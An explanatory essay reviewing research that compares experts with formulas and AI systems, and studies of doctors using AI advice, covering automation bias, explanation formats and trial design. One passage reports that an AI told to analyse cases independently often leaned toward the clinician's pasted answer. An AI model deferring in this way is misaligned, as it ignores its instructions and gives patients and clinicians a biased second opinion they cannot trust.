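An institution considering handing a decision to software can give the same cases to people and to the software, and score their answers separately. Psychologists have compared experts with simple formulas this way for more than 70 years, and medical researchers now compare doctors with language models.

### Experts and simple formulas

Paul Meehl's 1954 book, the source of the broken-leg example, was mainly a review of such comparisons. He asked how best to combine a set of facts about a person into a prediction. He compared the clinical method, in which an expert thinks the case over, sometimes with colleagues, with the mechanical method, in which someone enters the facts into an equation or a table. The mechanical method generally did better, and this held as the evidence grew. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal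 (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found that the mechanical method was almost always at least as accurate as the clinical one.

Mechanical prediction had a modest advantage. Grove, Zald and colleagues found in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) that it was about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially more accurate in only 33% to 47% of the studies they reviewed, depending on the analysis. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which pooled 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods only "somewhat" more accurate. But a formula that is only as accurate as an expert may still be attractive, because it costs almost nothing to use.

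The formulas didn't have to be sophisticated. Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) gives an example from the University of Oregon's psychology department, where the faculty rated 111 graduate students who had been there for up to several years. A regression, which finds the weights that best fit past data, predicted these ratings from test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's previous college. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with the faculty ratings, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation for the admissions committee's average rating was 0.19. When Dawes put the three measures on a common scale and weighted them equally, the correlation rose to 0.48. Weights calculated from a small sample partly reflect accidents of that sample, and equal weights avoid this.

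This famous example is weaker evidence than it looks. Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students to test the committee, because its rating scale had changed from year to year. With so few students, the committee's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6. The committee had also rejected applicants it rated poorly, which narrowed the differences among those who enrolled and probably lowered its correlation. The wider literature is better evidence. Dawes searched it and found no study in which clinical judgement did better when both methods used the same coded facts.

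That condition matters, because it excludes broken legs. If the expert may use only what is in the formula, knowing something else can't help.

Dawes also thought the formulas depended on experts, who are good at deciding which facts matter but bad at combining them. He cites a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The doctors recorded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the features they recorded did predict survival.

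### The cost of inconsistency

Experts combine their own observations badly partly because they don't treat the same facts the same way each time. Researchers can show this by building a formula that predicts an expert's judgements, then using it in the expert's place. In one study that Dawes describes, 29 clinical psychologists tried to tell neurosis from psychosis using personality tests. For 26 of them, the formula that imitated the psychologist was more accurate than the psychologist. Each formula used only that psychologist's own way of weighing the test results, but applied it identically every time.

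Suppose the consistent part of a doctor's estimates has a correlation of 0.40 with her patients' outcomes, and half the variance in her estimates comes from her mood, her tiredness and the patient she saw before, which are unrelated to the outcomes. Her actual estimates then have a correlation of 0.40 × √0.5, or about 0.28. A formula that copied only the consistent part would have a correlation of 0.40 without any new medical knowledge.

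Formulas that imitate experts do not always outperform them. Dawes reports a study of 43 loan officers who judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the firms, and the formulas that imitated them were right about 72%. When another researcher rescaled the financial figures before building the formulas, most of them did better than the officers. The result therefore depended on the scaling, which a bank might easily get wrong.

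Experts also differ from one another. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call unwanted variation in judgements of the same case "noise", and their book *Noise* collects many examples. At one insurance company, the premiums that two underwriters set for the same customer typically differed by 55%, about five times as much as most of the underwriters and executives expected. Two psychiatrists who independently diagnosed 426 hospital patients agreed on the illness only half the time. In another study, 208 criminal judges considered 16 imaginary cases and were unanimous on imprisonment in only three. For one crime, the average recommendation was 1.1 years in prison, but one judge recommended 15 years.

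These errors don't cancel out. If the right premium is $10,000 and two underwriters quote $8,000 and $12,000, the company's average is correct, but it loses money on the first customer and probably loses the second to a competitor. The average squared error is the square of the bias (the average error) plus the variance of the noise. If the bias and the standard deviation of the noise are both $2,000, removing all the noise, as a fixed formula does, halves the average squared error.

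Consistency does not remove bias, however. The program that ranked patients by their expected health costs treated patients with the same records the same way, but it underestimated the needs of Black patients wherever hospitals used it. People can also reduce noise without a formula by averaging several independent judgements. Averaging may not be enough if the experts share a mistake, and the Oregon committee's rating was already an average.

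### New York's judges and the problem of selective labels

Bail is a harder test for software, because judges can also use what they learn in the courtroom, which the software lacks. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studied more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers trained a program to predict this risk from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

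Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that if the program had chosen whom to detain, the city could have reduced missed court appearances by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people. The city could instead have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed appearances.

Estimates like these are hard to make because of a problem called selective labels. Researchers can see whether a released defendant came back to court, but not whether a jailed defendant would have. If the program would release someone the judge jailed, nobody knows whether that would have been a mistake. The judge may have seen something alarming that isn't in the record.

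The researchers partly solved this by comparing strict and lenient judges, who received similar cases because the courts assigned cases more or less at random. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, of whom 15 fail to return, and strict judges release 80, of whom 12 fail to return. The program starts with the lenient judges' 90, whose outcomes are all known, and detains the ten it rates as riskiest. If six of those ten failed to return, the program would have nine failures among its 80 released defendants, compared with the strict judges' 12.

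The method can only estimate the effects of detaining more people than lenient judges do. To estimate what would happen if the program released people whom even lenient judges jail, the researchers had to assume that these people would behave much like released defendants with similar records. The headline figures rely partly on this assumption and are too optimistic if judges often jail people for good reasons that aren't in the record.

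Some evidence suggests that such reasons are uncommon. Kleinberg and colleagues built a model that imitated the judges, as other researchers had done with the psychologists, and it chose better than the judges did. They concluded that whatever led judges away from their usual practice, such as a bad mood or a defendant's appearance, mostly added error rather than useful private knowledge.

The study does not establish that the judges made worse decisions overall, because, as Tasioulas argues, bail involves more than predicting risk. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several other goals, including less violent crime and smaller racial disparities, and found that the program could improve on the judges' results for those too. But court records don't measure the harm that detention does to a defendant's children.

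Other tests have produced a smaller gap or none. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, paid members of the public to read short descriptions of real defendants and predict who would reoffend within two years. Groups of 20, deciding by majority vote, were right about 67% of defendants, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the test and got nearly the same result, but on three other datasets the algorithms did better. The gap was especially large when participants were not told after each answer whether they had been right. Real judges seldom get such quick feedback, so the larger gap is probably closer to what happens in court.

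### Outcomes that are hard for anyone to predict

Formulas can be more accurate than experts and still predict poorly. Dawes noted that in typical studies comparing the two, the predictions of both correlate only weakly with outcomes. The Fragile Families Challenge tested how much better modern methods could do. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, gave 160 teams data on 4,242 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering each child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

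The organisers scored each prediction by how much of the variation between families it explained. The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship (such as going without food or having the electricity cut off), but only about 5% in each of the other four outcomes. A simple regression with four variables chosen by a researcher did almost as well as the best machine learning models.

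For comparison, the equal-weights formula at Oregon had a correlation of 0.48, so it explained 23% of the variation (0.48 squared). The outcomes are too different to compare directly, but 40 years of new methods and thousands of extra variables did not make life outcomes easy to predict.

Lundberg and colleagues (2024) later interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They traced the errors partly to influences missing from the data and partly to the limits of what a model can learn from a few thousand families. Data on more families would help with the second problem, but not with unrecorded influences such as a stroke of luck.

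No teachers or social workers made predictions for comparison in the challenge, and they might have done even worse, so it does not show that human judgement is better, although it is sometimes used to argue for it. It does give an agency reason to doubt any person or company that claims to know which nine-year-olds will be in trouble at 15. If an agency cannot predict who will need help, it may do better to offer help more widely than to argue about whether people or machines should make the predictions.

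### Language models and doctors

The formulas in Meehl's review needed someone to turn each case into numbers. Language models can work from a doctor's notes, so they can be tested on ordinary medical records. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, with two experienced physicians. All three used the written records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital and listed possible diagnoses at three stages of care. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing which came from the model, and could almost never tell.

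The table gives the share of patients for whom the list contained the right diagnosis or a very close one.

| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First examination by a doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to the hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, when the records contained the least information, o1 identified the illness of 51 patients, while the two physicians identified 42 and 38. By admission, it led the better physician by two patients, 62 to 60. Its advantage was therefore largest at triage, where a second opinion might be most useful because staff have to act quickly on little information.

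The study involved only two physicians, and all the patients came from one hospital. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* (2026), Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out that the study doesn't analyse where the model failed. If most of its errors concerned elderly patients or people who speak little English, a good average would not mean that the model works well for them.

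Brodeur and colleagues also ran five experiments with prepared cases. On questions about how to manage five patients, a preview version of o1 had a median score of 89%, while doctors in an earlier study, using ordinary reference sources, had scored 34%. On six diagnostic puzzles, its median was 97% against 74% for doctors, but with so few cases the difference could have been chance. Another experiment used data from 553 practitioners who had estimated the probability of disease before and after a test. Their estimates varied much more than the model's, the kind of noise Kahneman and his co-authors describe.

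These results differ markedly from earlier ones. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* (Takahashi, von Liechti and Tarshizi, 2025) cites a review of 83 studies, mostly of older models such as GPT-4. The models' overall diagnostic accuracy was 52.1%. Non-expert physicians did about as well, and expert physicians were 15.8% more accurate.

Some of the largest reported gaps between AI and doctors come from tests that handicap the doctors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Microsoft-affiliated study in which an AI system diagnosed at least 80% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers did not let them use a search engine or consult a colleague, as they would in practice. The journal that published the cases had also chosen them because they were unusual.

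Models also do badly on some tests. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models step by step on 29 standard cases from a medical manual. The models did best at naming the final diagnosis once they had all the findings. They did worst at differential diagnosis, which means listing the illnesses that could explain the early signs, and often failed more than 80% of these questions. Rao and colleagues conclude that language models settle on one answer too soon and should not make clinical decisions about patients without supervision.

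The two teams scored the lists differently, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the emergency study, where o1 was best at an early stage. Brodeur and colleagues gave high marks to a list that included the right illness. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. If a question has ten options and a model judges each correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole list right only about 20% of the time. The failure rate of 80% therefore doesn't mean the models usually overlooked the patient's illness.

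Rao and colleagues also left the models' optional reasoning settings switched off and did not test any doctors. Their results show which tasks are hardest for the models, but doctors might find the same tasks hardest. The study doesn't support Rao and colleagues' claim that doctors are better at keeping several possibilities open.

All these tests lag behind the technology. The newest models that Rao and colleagues tested came out in late 2025, and o1 dates from 2024. Thomas Buckley, who helped test o1, told a reporter that this was like "ancient history", according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World E.R. Patients in a New Study* (2026). Newer models probably diagnose written cases at least as well, so a hospital's argument for keeping doctors should not rest on the hope that software will stay worse at this task.

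### Law, forecasting and other professional work

Evidence from outside medicine is thinner, partly because many tests of professional work don't include professionals' answers. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 lawyers and finance specialists wrote 1,100 realistic questions and a checklist for marking each answer. The best model scored 0.37 out of 1 on the hard legal questions and 0.50 on the full legal set. The hard questions were defined as those on which the tested models had done worst, so a low score was expected. No lawyers answered the questions, and a busy lawyer might also miss half the points on a colleague's checklist. When two experts graded the same answers, their agreement was 0.59 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

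OpenAI's GDPval compares AI models' work with that of human experts. Margondai and colleagues report that it has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and graded the work without knowing who had done it. In 2025, the graders rated the best model's work as equal to or better than the human expert's in just under half the comparisons. OpenAI was testing its own products as well as others', and the graders often disagreed, but the rate had roughly tripled in one generation of models.

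A test can also find no difference because it is too small to detect one. In *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, Lindskog, Öttl and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots and a panel of three physiotherapists to summarise guidance on knee rehabilitation and apply it to short cases. Three other specialists rated both sets of results as good. The study used only two documents for the summaries, so it could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

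Forecasting offers a cleaner test because nobody knows the answers when the test begins, so a model can't have been trained on them. In *ForecastBench* (2024), Karger and colleagues found that expert forecasters were more accurate than the best language model. The models tested are now two years old, so the result is weak evidence about what current ones can do.

### Questions that an accuracy score cannot answer

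Most of these tests give the person and the machine a fixed set of facts. In an emergency department, somebody has to obtain those facts by questioning a frightened patient, noticing that he winces when he turns, and deciding which test to order. Takahashi and colleagues doubt that a language model could do this adequately. The records that o1 used contained the results of other people's questions and examinations, so the test can't show how well o1 would have done without them. Brodeur and colleagues recognise this limit and add that emergency decisions are often about which patients to treat first and where to send them, rather than the exact diagnosis. They call for trials with real patients.

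A test also needs a correct answer. Researchers can look up whether a defendant came back to court, but not the right sentence for a burglar. Published comparisons are therefore most informative about decisions with checkable answers, where the case that people are indispensable is weakest.

Even when a case has a correct answer, counting correct diagnoses treats all mistakes as equally bad. At triage, o1 missed the diagnosis for 25 of the 76 patients and the better physician missed it for 34, but Brodeur and colleagues did not report how many of the missed illnesses were dangerous. They scored "cannot-miss" diagnoses separately in another experiment, which used prepared cases. The preview version of o1 did not do significantly better than physicians on those diagnoses.

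## Experiments on people working with AI advice

A hospital that buys diagnostic software usually keeps its doctors, so it needs to know how well they do with the software's help. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people working with AI advice. In a typical experiment, people work through a set of cases, some of them see an AI system's advice, and the researchers score everyone's answers. People with advice usually do better than people without it, but often worse than the AI alone.

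### The average result across 420 papers

The largest summary of these experiments is *AutoAnalysis*. In its October 2026 edition, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outscored people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). The experimenters had also tested the AI alone in only 171 of the comparisons. In these, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations lower (0.18 to 0.52) than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

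Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual scores vary. Suppose people working alone average 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 20. A g of 0.53 then means that people with AI average about 71, which is higher than roughly 70% of the scores of people working alone. A g of −0.35 means that people with AI average 7 points lower than people working alone. Using a common unit lets researchers pool tests of speed, accuracy and creative quality, but the same 0.53 could represent faster report writing or more cancers found.

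The comparison with the better solo performer is slightly biased against the pair, because the researchers pick that performer after seeing the scores. If the person, the AI and the pair were all equally good, luck would still make one of the two solo scores higher than the other. With 50 scores behind each average, this would produce a g of about −0.08, so it probably explains only a small part of the shortfall.

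Results varied widely between experiments. I², the estimated share of that variation that isn't due to chance in who took part, was 93% for the gain and 94% for the shortfall, so a hospital can't assume that its own doctors would gain 0.53. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out the experiments with unusual results, the gain fell to 0.45 and the shortfall to 0.20, both still clearly different from zero.

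For this summary, AI agents built on OpenAI's models searched for papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check rather than a formal test. Another agent, built on an Anthropic model, also re-examined 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full texts, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. With a sample of only 30, about one paper in ten could still contain such errors.

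An earlier analysis, which has almost no experiments in common with the later one, gives some support to the overall pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23.

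In the 2024 results, people and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

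Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. A stronger AI also leaves fewer mistakes for people to correct. On either explanation, better models should help people more but make synergy harder to achieve. The 2026 results fit the prediction that better models help more, since people gained more from AI where it was stronger than they were.

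### Doctors working with chatbots

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know who had used GPT-4 gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, and the confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 points.

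GPT-4 alone scored 92% in an exploratory comparison, in which the researchers ran the model three times on the six cases. Its lead over the unaided physicians could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30 points. The researchers had also refined their prompt, while the physicians had to write their own. The scoring rewarded complete answers, which a chatbot can produce easily but which take up a physician's limited time.

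The same team ran a second trial on questions that often have no single right answer, such as whether to biopsy a lung nodule immediately in a patient who may not come back. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, tested 92 physicians on five such cases. Physicians given GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it (95% CI 2.7 to 10.2) and spent about two minutes longer on each case. They may have used the extra time to think carefully, but the graders did not deduct points for wrong suggestions, so they may have scored higher partly by writing more.

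Both trials used a model from 2023, and later ones have tried other models and other ways of working:

- Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 clinicians a version of GPT-4 that made its own assessment and could then write a comparison of its views with theirs.
- Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, tested 68 students on three cases, half of them with GPT-4o.
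- Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult kidney cases to 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, and showed 53 of them suggestions from GPT-5.

The scores in the table measure different things, so they are comparable across a row but not down a column.

| Trial | Model | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
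|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4 | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Goh and colleagues, management | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.7% | 43.0% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI's opinion first | GPT-4 | 75% | 87% | 85% |
| Roemer and colleagues | GPT-4o | 32.4% | 71.6% | 77.5% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 77.1% | 57.5% |

(Everett and colleagues also give the model's own score as 90%. Neither figure differs significantly from the clinicians' 85%.)

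The kidney trial used the newest model, and its doctors gained much more than those in the first GPT-4 trial. They still scored about 20 points below GPT-5 alone. Part of their gain may come from an easier comparison, because the doctors without AI had no other resources to consult.

Only the students did better than the model, and that result depends on a single case. The percentages imply that the students gave 79 right answers out of 102 and the model 73. In one of the three cases, the model was right only six times out of 34. In the other two, it was right 67 times out of 68, while the students using it were right 61 times. If all three cases had been like those two, the trial would have shown no synergy.

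### Following wrong advice

That unusual case also shows how advice can make people's diagnoses less accurate. The patient was a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, and 73.5% of the students in the AI group named the disease before they consulted GPT-4o. The model usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which begins in childhood. After the students saw its answers, 52.9% were right. Two students asked the model about the age limit for the juvenile disease and kept their correct diagnosis.

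The advice also raised the students' confidence from 5.2 to 7.0 on a ten-point scale. Among students without the model, those who were more confident were more often right, but among those who used it, confidence no longer predicted whether they were right. A senior doctor who checks a junior's work mainly when the junior sounds unsure could therefore miss errors the junior made confidently.

Experienced people are also prone to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%. The results don't show how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion.

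*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below its level without AI advice. The review also reports that people defer more to an AI when its answer is harder to check, which is often when checking matters most.

A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as the software may not have copied it, because some cases mislead everyone. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) allowed for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and an AI assistant listened to all of them but displayed its suggestions in only some. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they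 could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't.

By these estimates, about 70% of the apparent copying would have happened anyway. The study was too small to tell whether the remaining 17 percentage points were automation bias or chance. Overall, one of the doctor's three diagnoses was right in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant, up from 62.3% without it. However, the doctors without the assistant had no reference sources, and one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes it.

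### Rejecting correct advice

Doctors in the kidney trial lost far more accuracy by ignoring GPT-5's correct suggestions than by accepting its wrong ones. They gave their own diagnosis first, then saw the model's suggestions and could change their answer. In 178 cases the doctor was wrong at first and the model was right, but the doctor ended up with the right diagnosis in only 85 of them. If the doctors had also corrected the other 93, they would have done better than the model alone.

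The trial is less clear about how doctors handle wrong advice. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after the doctor saw a wrong suggestion. But judging from the totals, the 69 seem to include every answer that was right at first, even those where the model agreed with the doctor. The rate of one in 69 may therefore overstate how well the doctors resisted bad advice.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, examines why experts underuse advice. They asked radiologists to estimate the chances of various diseases from chest X-rays, with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI's predictions did not consistently improve the radiologists' assessments, but the clinical history did.

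Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who combines evidence by the rules of probability, and found two mistakes. The first was giving the AI's evidence too little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the odds of pneumonia at 1 to 4, a 20% chance, from her own reading, and the AI's result is independent evidence that should multiply those odds by 16. The odds should then become 4 to 1, an 80% chance. If she gives the AI's evidence only half its proper weight, she multiplies the odds by 4, the square root of 16, and ends up at 50%.

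The second mistake was correlation neglect, which means counting the same evidence twice when both she and the AI have used it. The two mistakes can partly cancel out for a particular patient, because a radiologist who undervalues the AI's evidence also gives less weight to the part they share. But they didn't do so reliably enough for the radiologists to get the full benefit of the AI. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is best to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and seldom to a radiologist with AI advice.

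The radiologists performed better when they had the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, so in this experiment people did contribute facts the AI was missing. But they had difficulty combining those facts with the AI's findings.

The reason physicians in the first GPT-4 trial gained so little is less clear. Goh and colleagues suggest that poor prompting may have been one reason. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a later analysis of physicians' chat logs that provides some evidence against this. Some physicians pasted in the whole case, while others copied parts of it, wrote summaries or typed short searches, and none of these methods was associated with higher scores. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of the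 proposed explanations.

### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

Having the AI explain its advice often fails to help people tell good advice from bad. Bansal and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), tested explanations on tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, so they did not improve on telling people how confident the AI was.

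The two large analyses differ on whether explanations help. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference and suggested that researchers study other things. The 2026 analysis found that people improved more over working alone when the AI explained its answers. This may be because a language model can write an explanation that a doctor can argue with, whereas earlier systems often highlighted part of an image or listed influential variables. But the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in many other ways, and the 2026 finding concerns augmentation rather than synergy.

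Different kinds of explanation may also have different effects. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from a medical journal's picture quiz. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Compared with working alone, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points (5.3 to 19.2). The diagnosis without reasoning raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but either gain could have been due to chance.

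The lists of alternative diagnoses seemed to discourage independent thought. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw a list adopted that choice 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the reasons given were sound. When shown step-by-step reasoning instead, radiologists adopted a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors stop thinking of other diseases because the five listed look like a complete set.

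However, the advice differed in accuracy as well as format. GPT-4 was more accurate when asked to reason step by step, getting four of the 20 cases wrong, compared with five when it gave only a diagnosis and seven when it gave a list, counting its first choice. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the model did equally well in all three formats, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. The group given lists scored 96% and the group given reasoning scored 94%. But this comparison leaves out many of the cases where reasoning could have helped, and another analysis that adjusted for the model's mistakes still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The format may matter, but some of the 12-point difference probably came from more accurate advice. In every format, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than the radiologists who used it.

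*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) reports that models' suggestions helped less experienced physicians, but not specialists, diagnose rare blood diseases. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit, and adding step-by-step reasoning didn't restore it.

An explanation is most useful when it gives people something they can check themselves. A student who reads "juvenile idiopathic arthritis" can ask about the age limit and compare it with the patient's age. A long, fluent explanation of joint inflammation would not help the student choose between the diagnoses, because it would support either one equally well.

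### Designs meant to support thinking

Other designs change what people do rather than what they read. For example, people can be made to answer before they see the advice, so that it can't shape their first impression. Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar measures, such as making people wait for the advice, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People accepted wrong advice less often with these measures than with ordinary explanations, but they gave their lowest ratings to the designs that helped most with this.

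Everett and colleagues compared the two orders directly in a trial and found no advantage in having clinicians answer before they saw the AI's opinion. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

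The AI's behaviour may be part of the reason. Clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but judging by the transcripts, it often didn't, and its opinion leaned towards the clinician's. A hospital that wants a second opinion should withhold the doctor's first answer from the AI until the AI has given its own.

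People asked to answer before seeing AI advice may also put less thought into that first answer than the design intends, because they know advice is coming. In the kidney trial, doctors who expected AI suggestions got 25.4% of cases right on their first attempt, while doctors who would get no help got 37.2%. Chance differences between the groups may explain part of this gap. But if expecting advice caused some of it, comparing doctors' answers before and after advice exaggerates how much the advice helps.

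Miller proposes a system that criticises the person's own idea instead of giving an answer. In *From Evidence to Decision*, such a tool made people more sceptical of advice and more accurate overall, but one experiment is weak support for a general recommendation. Everett and colleagues' system also criticised the clinician's ideas, but it gave its own diagnosis as well, so we can't tell from their trial which part helped.

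Whether scepticism improves a user's decisions also depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose a new design lowers acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 40% but raises rejection of correct advice from 20% to 25%, on questions with two possible answers. If the AI is right about 700 of 1,000 patients, users make 60 fewer errors in the 300 cases where it is wrong and 35 more in the 700 where it is right, a net gain of 25 correct decisions. If the AI is right about 900, they make 20 fewer errors and 45 more, a net loss of 25. A design that worked well with a 2021 model could therefore do harm with a more accurate 2026 model, so hospitals would have to test it again after each major upgrade.

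Dividing the work is the most promising alternative, but researchers have seldom tested it. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, and their average synergy of 0.22 could easily have been due to chance. The 2026 analysis found that experiments with some division of labour showed larger gains over people working alone, and better results relative to whichever of the person or the AI did better alone.

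Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, because they examined many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons. Researchers who check a dozen irrelevant features have a 46% chance of finding at least one that looks significant at the usual 5% level. Tasks that are easy to divide may also be easier in other ways.

In the referral clinic, the software might read the patient's forty pages of notes and estimate her risk, while the doctor examines her and asks how she feels about further tests. Dividing the work this way would avoid producing two estimates of the same probability that the doctor then has to reconcile. An experiment could score the software's estimate, but not the doctor's conversation with the patient about what matters to her.

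Training users may help as well. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, where physicians took a course on AI and then scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without it. That gain is much larger than in the first GPT-4 trial. But all the physicians took the course, so the trial doesn't show how much the training contributed.

### What short written cases leave out

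Like the tests of people against machines, most of these experiments give the person and the AI the same written facts. The doctor therefore has no extra facts to contribute, which removes one of the main reasons to expect synergy. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did give doctors extra information, and it helped. Written cases may therefore underestimate what a doctor can add, although a doctor on a busy ward may not have time to add it.

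The test cases are also tidier than real medical notes. Goh and colleagues adapted their diagnostic cases from real patients, but clinicians had already chosen what to include. They also replaced telltale medical terms with plain descriptions, such as a "purple, red, lacy rash", so that the wording wouldn't give away the answer. Real notes contain contradictions, out-of-date drug lists and tests that nobody has followed up, which could confuse a model or a doctor.

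The AI may also make mistakes more often in experiments than in practice. Spitzer and colleagues left out cases that were too easy, and Cusacovich and colleagues chose hard ones to test the system under strain. A participant who sees several wrong suggestions in an hour has a reason to stay alert. A doctor whose software has been right 200 times in a row may have stopped checking by the time it makes a mistake, so short experiments could understate automation bias. They could also understate the benefits of AI advice, because that doctor has had time to learn which kinds of patient the software handles badly.

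Participants in these experiments have little at stake. Goh and colleagues paid physicians $100 to $200 for an hour, and no patient suffered if they were wrong. Fear of harming someone might make a doctor check advice more carefully, or it might push her to follow the software because that is easier to defend afterwards. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

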